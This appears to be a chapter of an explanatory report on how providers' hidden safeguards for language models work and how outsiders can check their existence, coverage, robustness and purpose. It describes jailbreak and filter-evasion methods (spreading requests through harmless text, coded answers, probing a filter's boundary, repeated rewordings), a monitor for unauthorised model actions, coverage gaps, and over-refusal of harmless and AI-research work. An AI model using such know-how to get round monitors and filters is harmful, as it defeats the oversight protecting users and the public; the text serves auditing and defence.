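# Hidden safeguards in deployed AI systems: what they are and how outsiders can check them

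## What counts as a hidden safeguard, and what an outsider must establish

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, run other systems around the model. Some check the user's account, some screen prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and some review stored conversations afterwards. A safeguard is any measure the provider uses to prevent, detect or limit harmful use of a model it has released. It is hidden if the provider does not show the user, at the time, that it is operating, even if the company has described it at length in a public document.

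Safeguards can be hidden for ordinary reasons. Much of their work happens after the answer has been sent, and knowing the details of a filter helps people get round it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published account of one model's tests and safeguards, describes its safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report that contains further details, some of them potentially useful to attackers. Outsiders, including users, business customers, researchers and regulators, therefore know about these safeguards mainly from what companies have chosen to publish.

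### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks about growing a virus in a laboratory. The question goes through roughly the following steps, though their order differs somewhat between companies and some checks run at the same time.

The provider first checks the account. A banned account gets no answer, and a user who has hit a usage limit gets an error. Many people use a model through another company's product, which sends their requests to the provider through an API, an interface between programs. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one person without affecting the others. A user whose identifier is blocked gets an error on every later request. Past behaviour can also change how the provider treats a user who still has access. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its filters more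 sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Neither document mentions notifying the user.

The prompt filter comes next and usually consists of classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or harmful. (The chapter on filters covers how companies build them.) Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each checking for one kind of harm. They may check much more than the question. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger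 a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees no sign of the filter if the question about the virus passes, but may see a notice, a delay or a refusal if it does not. OpenAI has used the message "This content can't be shown".

A provider can respond to a flagged prompt by changing what the model receives instead of blocking the prompt. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about worrying things in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and can give them to ChatGPT when a later conversation raises a serious safety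 concern. The post describes no notice to the user when this happens. A provider can also hand a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is known as fallback. Anthropic tells the user when Claude has switched models and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

The question then reaches the model itself, which developers have trained to refuse some requests and to answer others only in part, leaving out the dangerous detail. Either way, the user sees ordinary prose in the assistant's usual voice.

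If the model does begin to answer, an answer filter can still stop it. For higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers. A probe is a classifier that takes little compute and reads the numbers inside the model instead of the text it produces. When the probe finds signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops. To the user, the pause can look like a slow connection. GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as deleting data. If that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues.

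From here on, the user mostly sees nothing. The provider may store the exchange, and how much it stores depends on the contract. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, looks for signs of recurring abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Automated systems review the sample first, and people review it where necessary. Some customers are approved to switch off storage and human review, though automated review can continue. Other providers offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Customers with zero data retention can face other safeguards instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional blocking of individual suspicious requests from these customers.

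Offline monitoring is later analysis that looks for misuse a single exchange does not reveal. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find large-scale misuse, such as a propaganda campaign made up of a hundred posts that might each look harmless. The company also compares an account's activity with typical patterns, and follows hacker forums and social media for signs of misuse that its other systems have missed.

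Flagged material can then go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because automated systems may detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. At Microsoft, human reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.

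The process becomes visible to the user again if the provider sends a warning, restricts access to certain abilities or closes the account. OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals. The notice can be hard to connect with anything the user did. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the whole account, so a warning may not be traceable to a single prompt. If a company that builds on OpenAI's models has not given its users separate identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access because of one user's suspicious traffic.

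### Told, disclosed, undisclosed

A safeguard on this path can stand in one of three relations to the user.

If the provider tells the user when a safeguard acts, as with the switch of models in Claude, the safeguard is not hidden, at least while it is acting.

A provider may also disclose a safeguard in a document and then run it silently. Nearly all storage and later analysis falls into this category, as do inserted instructions. A silent safeguard may alter the answer, as one restriction in the first release of Claude Fable 5 did before Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. This kind of disclosure helps people who read system cards, but very few of the people whose requests the safeguard affects read them.

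In other cases, the provider does not disclose the safeguard at all. Outsiders cannot list these safeguards, but they need not be sinister. OpenAI's internal report on Astra, for example, contains information the company withholds on purpose. Sometimes part of an undisclosed safeguard comes to light. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT was switching to a more restrictive model on emotional topics without notifying users. OpenAI spoke openly about the switching, but The Decoder reported that it was users who identified one of the variants that answered them.

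The same safeguard can fall into different classes for different people. A developer who calls Claude Fable 5 through the API and has set up fallback receives a response that names the model that answered and usually includes a marker where one model took over from another. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in the same conversation may go directly to the substitute model for about an hour after a fallback. The responses to those requests still name the model but don't include the marker. Anthropic tells users of its own apps about fallback, but a developer who builds an app on the same model decides whether to tell its users.

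### Why a refusal does not show which layer produced it

Suppose a user asks a question about a virus and gets the reply "I can't help with that." The refusal may come from the model's training, a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, an instruction the provider quietly added to the system prompt, or a note saved from a conversation last week. All of these act through the model, so the model writes the refusal in each case.

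A developer has more information. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* sorts refusals in the Claude API into three types. If a classifier intervenes, the response carries the stop reason "refusal". If the input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. If the model itself declines, the response is ordinary text. These differences are a good test for many purposes, but not a fully reliable one. Bricken, Murag and Grace wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide from June 2026, that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear under that same stop reason. The current documentation separates them, so the meaning of a refusal logged in the summer may depend on the date. A response usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but Anthropic leaves that field empty when the refusal fits no named category.

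The block may come from a company other than the one that made the model. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an image filter for child abuse material that Google runs on requests to Claude, separate from Anthropic's filters. An app's developer can also add another filter, or replace the provider's message with a friendlier one.

A notice also does not show what the provider has concluded about the user. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a message about extra checks does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, the message depended partly on the account's recent activity, so two people could send identical prompts and see different things.

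A user's report that "the filter blocked me" is therefore weak evidence about any particular filter. A normal answer is equally weak evidence that no safeguard acted, since a monitor may have flagged the exchange for review. Anyone collecting such reports should record the exact message, model, product, time and request ID, which OpenAI asks for when a user disputes a block.

### Four questions about each layer

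An outsider judging a claimed safeguard has to establish four things, and establishing one does not establish the others.

1. Does it exist?
2. Does it cover all the traffic it should?
3. Does it work against people who are trying to defeat it?
4. Does the provider use it only for the stated purpose?

An outsider can easily confirm that a safeguard exists when the provider tells the user about it, because the notice or error code is visible. For a silent safeguard, the outsider starts from a document, which is an unverified claim and may be out of date. Noticing no effect is weak evidence that there is no safeguard, because a system that only stores and analyses conversations doesn't change the answers.

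Coverage is the share of traffic, products and access routes on which a safeguard runs. It is seldom total, even when the company is candid. OpenAI does not run its monitor for unauthorised actions on GPT-6 Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface, because it says the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On some requests through a newer interface, the monitor runs and can raise alerts, but it cannot link the requests together or pause the conversation automatically. Coverage can also vary while an update is being rolled out. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, the new version went first to its own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. A customer of those clouds could have learned little about the classifier on their own route from a test on claude.ai that month.

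Whether a safeguard works depends on who is attacking it. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a system's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so across a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. On that view, the answer to the third question is how much time and effort an attacker needs. The usual way to estimate this is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the safeguards with the provider's permission to find weaknesses. To interpret the results, one has to know exactly what they attacked. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test ran on the model alone, without the filters used in deployment.

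Making a safeguard more resistant to attack can also make it block more harmless requests. Its errors are either false negatives, which are harmful requests it lets through, or false positives, which are harmless requests it flags. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so its false negative rate was 17.1% and its false positive rate was 4.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 33.8% and 1%. Astra, the newer system, therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. If a company publishes only one of these rates, readers can't interpret it properly, because a filter that blocked everything would have no false negatives.

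The question of purpose arises because a system that can detect requests for weapons can also detect other kinds of request. Anthropic openly lists help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, among the categories of request that Claude's classifiers refuse. A rule about competitors serves a different purpose from a rule about pathogens, but the same kind of filter enforces both. With stored conversations, the worry is that a provider collects text to catch abuse and then uses it for something else. Microsoft customers who have approval to turn this storage off can check that the "ContentLogging" field in their account settings reads "false". They still have to trust Microsoft, because the field comes from its own system, and the field shows only whether the company keeps their text, not what happens to any text it keeps.

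## Turning company documents into a list of claims to check

Companies describe their safeguards in several kinds of document, which they write for different readers and revise at different rates. The same sentence can be good evidence in one kind of document and almost no evidence in another.

### What each kind of document can show

A system card describes a model at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. A card is usually the best place to learn which safeguards came with a model and how they performed in tests. But the company ran most of those tests before release, and the card covers later changes only if the company edits it.

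Anthropic (2026) explains in the Fable 5 card that its risk reports assess the overall danger given all its models and protections, while a card describes how one new model changes that assessment. Anthropic may therefore describe a safeguard only in the risk report if several models share it, so its absence from a card is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

A safety framework sets out in advance what a company will do when its models reach a given level of danger. It is a commitment, and no evidence that anything is running. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the Californian law SB 53 and other rules, so it matters which of them contains a promise. (The chapter on confidential review covers the legal duties.)

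Transparency pages are mostly indexes. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on July 23, 2026, has little detail on any one safeguard but includes some promises that are easy to check. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months, and lists a bug bounty for flaws in its classifiers and an address for reporting jailbreaks. Anyone can check the time between reports, or report a jailbreak and see how Anthropic responds.

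In a threat report, a company describes misuse that it found and stopped. This is evidence that the company's monitoring worked at least once. But the company chooses which cases to include, and the report can't show how much misuse the company missed. Counts of bans and appeals, which the chapter on account monitoring covers, have a similar limit.

Usage and retention terms show what a provider may do with a customer's text, which can be much more than it actually does. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic could therefore review a conversation weeks later, but the term doesn't show that it reviews any particular one.

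Developer documentation is the easiest kind to test because it specifies what a program will receive. A developer can trigger a block and check whether the response includes the promised reason and category. But companies often rewrite these pages, so a test result should give the dates of both the page and the test.

### From a vague sentence to a checkable claim

The claim "We monitor for misuse" is almost impossible to disprove, because it would be true even if one employee read one conversation a month. To check it, an outsider needs the layer of the system it applies to, its scope, a number, a date and the source of the evidence.

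Some sentences in company documents are already close to checkable claims. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI writes that a monitor checks all text and images that go into the image generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Because the claim covers "all" inputs, a single unchecked image would refute it. The sentence doesn't cover how often the monitor is right.

Other sentences take more work. In the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company writes that "certain conversations are scanned" so that it can block unsafe answers. Much further down, in the safeguards section, it describes a system that scans messages in all conversations. Both can be true. A fast classifier sorts every message by topic, and passes on only those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then reads these and decides whether to block the answer.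 "Certain conversations" fits the slower model and "all" fits the classifier. Put together, the two passages give a claim that someone could check:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Real-time monitor: a topic classifier, then a slower model that can block the answer |
| Scope | All conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, for biological, chemical and cyber harm only |
| Number | Caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a test set |
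| Date | July 9, 2026 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own test, on examples that its staff and subject experts had validated |

Filling in the fields also shows what is missing. The percentages are recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor caught, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate. It also doesn't give the number of examples, so a reader can't work out a margin of error. The test set mixes difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and invented examples. The monitor missed about a fifth of the cyber cases in this deliberately hard set, which doesn't mean it misses a fifth of real attacks. The monitor also doesn't cover fraud or propaganda, though someone reading quickly might think "all conversations" means it does.

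The date of a claim also matters. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and referred readers to the July card for details. The July description therefore still applies to the newer models, but the July percentages may not, because OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model.

For the evidence field, a result from outside the company counts for more than the company's own, provided the reader knows which layer the outsiders tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's November model on a task about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. An early version with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused, so the model's own training was contributing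 very little. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to help with this" was therefore true of the whole system throughout, but true of the model alone only after OpenAI changed it.

A claim can include a number and still be hard to check. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It gives no baseline, and "potentially harmful" can include plenty of harmless work, so the increase could come from better detection, more false positives or both. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, a figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This helps users judge whether the filters will interrupt their work. But if nearly all traffic is harmless,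 a filter that missed every dangerous request could produce the same figure.

### What the companies disclose about each layer

The table below lists claims to check for Anthropic and OpenAI, layer by layer. Entries with a date come from 2026 documents. "Not disclosed" means that the safeguards section of the relevant card leaves out the detail.

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | Very low refusal of harmless prompts in the areas its usage policy covers (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June) | Safe on 99.8% of severe biology prompts; no needless refusal on 97.8% of benign ones (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
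| Filters on prompts and answers | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development (Fable 5, June) | Monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with recall (GPT-5.6, July); false positive rate not disclosed |
| What follows a flag | In apps, a switch to an Opus model, with notice; in the API, a block unless the developer has chosen fallback (Fable 5, June) | A blocked answer; ChatGPT and Codex offer a retry on a less capable model (GPT-5.6, July) |
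| Action against accounts | More sensitive filters for repeat offenders (undated help page) | Extra monitoring, stricter blocking, lost access or a ban (GPT-6 Astra, September); thresholds not disclosed |
| Offline monitoring | Analysis of many summarised conversations together (2025) | Automated search for patterns across conversations (GPT-5.6, July); detection rate not disclosed |
| Storage | 30 days' retention as a condition of use (Fable 5, June) | Zero data retention still applies under the monitor for unauthorised actions, so OpenAI can't always explain a pause (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
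| Trusted access | Mythos 5 for vetted cyber defenders; a biology programme being rolled out (June) | Separate cyber and biology programmes, with monitoring still on (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

In the filters row, "distillation" means training another model on Claude's answers. The comparison leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so it can't show whether they disclose more or less than the companies it covers. Microsoft's Azure documentation, which the first chapter drew on, belongs in the rows on monitoring and storage.

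The entries go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, still describes a restricted public model and a less restricted one for trusted users, but a June entry about Fable 5 is only a starting point for checking its successor. OpenAI published a card for GPT-6.2 on November 17. Citing that card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI moved both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding the models less resistant to jailbreaks, and strengthened its protections against distillation. Those are the first two points to check when using the OpenAI column for the newest model.

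OpenAI gives more figures in these rows, and Anthropic is more specific about what the user and developer see after a flag. Neither difference is strong evidence of whose safeguards are better, since a company can publish a recall figure for a weak filter.

### Which details help an attacker

Companies often justify gaps like these by saying that disclosure would help attackers. This argument is much stronger for some details than for others.

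| Detail | Value to the public | Value to an attacker | Reasonable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | High: nobody can question a safeguard they have never heard of | Low for a filter that visibly blocks; somewhat higher for silent monitoring | Publish |
| Blocked categories | High: users can object to them | Low for broad topics; high for the exact wording of the rules | Publish topics, show testers the wording |
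| Error rates | High, if both kinds of error appear | Low for overall rates; higher when split by method of attack | Publish overall rates |
| Thresholds | Moderate: users could foresee a warning or ban | High: an attacker can stay just below them | Publish the consequences, show auditors the numbers |
| Training data | Moderate: may explain why a filter blocks harmless work | High: helps in building a copy to practise on | Describe the sources |
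| Uncovered routes | Very high: customers may be relying on protection they lack | Very high until the gap closes | Tell auditors at once, publish after the fix |

Companies can disclose that a safeguard exists and which broad categories it covers without helping attackers much. Someone who tries to misuse a model learns that it has a cyber filter the first time they are blocked, but an honest user who never triggers the filter may not know that it scans their messages. Overall error rates are nearly as easy to disclose. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show that its monitor caught fewer cyber cases than biology cases, but an attacker who learns this still has to find a method that works.

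Training data is different because an attacker who had a filter's training examples could build an imitation of the filter and attack that in private. The provider then wouldn't see most of the failed attempts and couldn't ban anyone for them. A general description carries less risk. OpenAI gives one for the safety training of its models, which uses real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples.

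It is hard to decide whether a company should disclose which routes a safeguard doesn't cover, because the information is useful to both the public and attackers. OpenAI has published one such gap, in Chat Completions. That disclosure carries little risk because the missing monitor is meant to detect the model acting on its own, so a human attacker gains little from knowing about it. Disclosing a gap in a biology filter would be more dangerous. Security researchers who find software flaws usually report them privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. The same process would suit gaps in safeguards, as long as someone outside the company knows when the time allowed for repair began.

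### Kerckhoffs's principle

An old objection to this way of sorting secrets starts with the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. Security engineers have since applied this idea to many other systems. They argue that a system that is safe only while its design is secret will fail when the secret leaks, and that until then few outsiders can look for its faults. On this view, if a provider is afraid to describe its filter, the filter is probably bad.

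The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, however. A cipher's secrecy depends on a short key, which the owner can replace in seconds and which an enemy can't work out by watching a well-designed system operate. A filter has no such key, and its provider wants to hide the boundary between requests that get through and requests that don't. Each answer or refusal reveals a little of that boundary. If an attacker could vary a single feature of a prompt smoothly and see which versions the filter blocked, they could halve the range with each try and locate the boundary to within about one part in a thousand after ten tries. Real prompts differ in many ways at once, so the search takes far longer, but the information leaks out in the same way.

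Repetition also helps an attacker who learns nothing from each attempt. The GPT-5.6 cyber monitor has 80.6% recall. If each reworded request had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past it, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 1 − 0.806⁵, or about 66%. For biology, at 94.8% recall, it is about 23%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of real attacks, because the test cases were hard, rewordings of one request are not independent, and the model may refuse by itself. They do suggest that hiding the design gives limited protection while the attacker can keep trying.

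OpenAI responds that one successful jailbreak is not enough for a cyberattacker. In its account, meaningful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and the effort would rise exponentially for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every turn. This is a good argument about ordinary jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak undermines it because the same trick works turn after turn.

Testers can still use Kerckhoffs's principle as a standard by giving attackers the design and seeing whether the safeguard holds. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6, giving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the exact wording of the policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it reported, but the institute expected more testing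 to turn up similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming organisations had feedback on blocking decisions at different stages and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The testers and the criteria differed, so we can't tell from the two results how much the safeguards improved.

The GPT-5.6 result suggests that the cyber safeguards would not yet work if their details were disclosed. A follower of Kerckhoffs would criticise that, but it also gives OpenAI a fair reason not to publish the policy wording. Attackers can learn about any filter by using it, so the provider's nearest equivalent to a key is its control over attempts: how many it allows, how soon it bans an account and how fast it repairs a known weakness. Publishing a design detail does harm to the extent that it saves an attacker attempts. Disclosing that a safeguard exists, which topics it covers and its overall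 error rates saves very few attempts.

### Reading redactions and change logs

A redaction is easiest to judge when it is marked, because a blacked-out sentence in a risk report shows readers where something is missing and what the surrounding argument was about. OpenAI's public summaries of its internal reports don't mark omissions, so readers know that details are missing but not where. If a summary doesn't mention a topic, that is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has no safeguard for it.

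A reader can check whether a company's stated reason for withholding a detail fits that detail. OpenAI withholds its detailed scenarios for biological attacks because they could themselves be dangerous, which is plausible, and it has shown them to selected outside parties for comment. It also withholds the names of products in which GPT-6 Astra found security flaws, because some systems may still lack a repair. That reason should no longer apply once those systems are repaired, so a reader can fairly ask for the names later. The risk of helping attackers would be a much weaker reason for withholding an overall false positive rate. Sometimes an outsider can report on what a redaction hides, as METR, an independent evaluator, has done after reading unredacted text from Anthropic (see the chapter on confidential review).

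Change logs can be incomplete. In the log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists corrected scores for a health test, a comparison chart that it removed to reduce confusion, and an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In that appendix, OpenAI applies the GPT-5.6 safeguards to those two models, but it doesn't mention safeguards in the log entry. Figures can also change without an entry. OpenAI warns that a card's scores for older models may come from later versions of them, so two cards can give different results for the same model and both be correct. Some additions are dated in the body of the text, such as one from August 3 in the GPT-5.6 card, so it helps to search for dates as well as read the log.

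The log in the Fable 5 card is short, and its most important item comes last. Anthropic revised the card on June 11, 2026, two days after publishing it. The first items are small: American spelling, a wrong model name on some figures, and a credit for an outside contributor. In the last item, Anthropic writes that it has "updated the behavior" of its safeguards on frontier LLM development, meaning building the most advanced language models. The card now describes a switch to an Opus model. Anthropic also deleted a footnote, and cut the word "further" from another passage to make clear that these safeguards no longer differ in kind from the others on Fable 5.

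So the log records a change in the product as well as in the text, which many logs would not. But it omits the old wording, so it doesn't show the fact that mattered most to users, which is that the first version gave them no notice. To find that, a reader needs an earlier copy or someone who quoted it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day before the revision. Comparing it with the new text shows that the change was narrow. Anthropic changed what happened after a request was flagged but kept the restriction. Both versions give the same examples of restricted work, including the design of AI chips. One sentence is almost unchanged, except that Anthropic now enforces its ban on building competing models "through classifiers" instead of "through our safeguards".

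The log also doesn't include a reason for the change. Anthropic's explanation to WIRED, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was "We made the wrong tradeoff". The original passage was on page 13 of the card. It drew an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics found the passage by reading the card, since Claude's answers would not have revealed it.

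## Filters that read prompts and answers

Anthropic uses classifiers to enforce the restriction on AI research that it revised in June, as well as its rules on weapons and hacking. Its researchers have published two papers on how they build such filters, so outsiders can follow most of the process, from the written rules to the error rates.

### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's method of the same name. The constitution is a list of rules in ordinary English that define which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals. Without the rules on permitted content, the filter would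 block far too much harmless chemistry.

The developers then generate a large number of synthetic labelled examples. A language model without safety training writes questions that fall under each rule and answers them, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and also uses a model to generate new attacks. It adds harmless text from contractors, not from Claude's users. The filter is quick to update because the developers can generate new examples directly from a new rule. However, it learns from questions written by a model, which may differ from what people really ask.

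Finally, the developers fine-tune a language model on these examples, meaning they train an existing model further for one job. The first generation had one filter that read the prompt before the model answered and another that read only the answer, while it was still appearing on the user's screen. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second filter estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

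In one comparison, the prompt filter accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from human attackers against several versions of the system. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model protected only by its own training. Adding the prompt filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well reduced it to 0.5%.

A system can also fail to block content that its classifier correctly flags. During the human tests, one attacker's apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the answer filter had flagged the content. An outsider assessing a filter therefore needs evidence about the whole system, because the classifier's accuracy doesn't reflect such bugs.

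### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two kinds of attack that got past this design. In one, the attacker spreads a request through harmless-looking text so that the prompt filter doesn't recognise it. In the other, the model answers in coded language, which looks harmless to a filter that reads only the answer.

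Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggested that someone could find a version that damaged the answers even less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, reads both together. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate was less than half the old one's, but with so few vulnerabilities, a result at least this good for the new system would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that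 a code whose meaning depends on the question is easier to recognise when the filter reads the question too. The new filter needed about 50% more compute than the old pair.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a computationally demanding filter on all of them is wasteful. The researchers therefore built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag only sends the exchange on for a closer check.

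In the first cascade, a screening classifier read every exchange and a stronger classifier then read about 10% of them. The screening classifier was about a third of the stronger one's size and cost about a third as much to run on each exchange. Because it ran on all of them, it still accounted for about 77% of the total cost. To save much more, the team had to make screening cost almost nothing.

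A probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed the numbers it uses. Anthropic's probe is linear, which means it multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. In symbols, p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of numbers (the model's internal activations), w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

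Training the probe is harder than running it because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to produce a score after every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless question about fermentation and only one later turns to a toxin, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to tokens on which the probe's score is high. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation then barely affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation affects it a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

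In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, using both scores before they are converted into probabilities. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe did with either one, so adding a second text classifier helped less. The probe flagged more harmless science questions when used alone, but that is acceptable in a screening stage.

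### What Anthropic's figures measure

In its plain-language summary of both generations, Anthropic compares them directly, although the figures come from different models and tests.

| Measure | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% in automated chemical-weapons tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers on a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
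| Added compute | 23.7%, estimated from a sample of Claude.ai queries | About 1%, if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more, in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.05% of queries, in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

The two results for attacks can't be compared directly. The 4.4% is the share of prepared attacks that succeeded, and the test set included kinds of attack that the developers had kept out of the training data. The 198,000 is the number of queries that red-teamers sent, including failed experiments. A high-risk vulnerability was a method that got answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. "One in 198,000" is therefore not the chance that a dangerous question gets an answer.

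A single finding also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% confidence interval around one event runs from almost zero to about 5.6 events, or 0.028 per thousand queries here. The older system's measured rate was 0.019 per thousand, so the test doesn't rule out that the two are equally strong. The red-teamers also failed to find a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, which is encouraging. But bounty participants had found none in the earlier cascade either, and experts working outside the bounty programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. (The chapter on attack testing covers such programmes.)

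The first paper reports results for two versions of the system, which are easy to mix up. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version with automated attacks, and the figures of 0.38% and 23.7% belong to that version. No version in the paper had both the human testing and the low refusal rate.

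Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues report it as the share of all queries flagged. The difference is tiny if nearly all the traffic is harmless. The researchers measured the figure in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system labels real traffic without affecting what users see.

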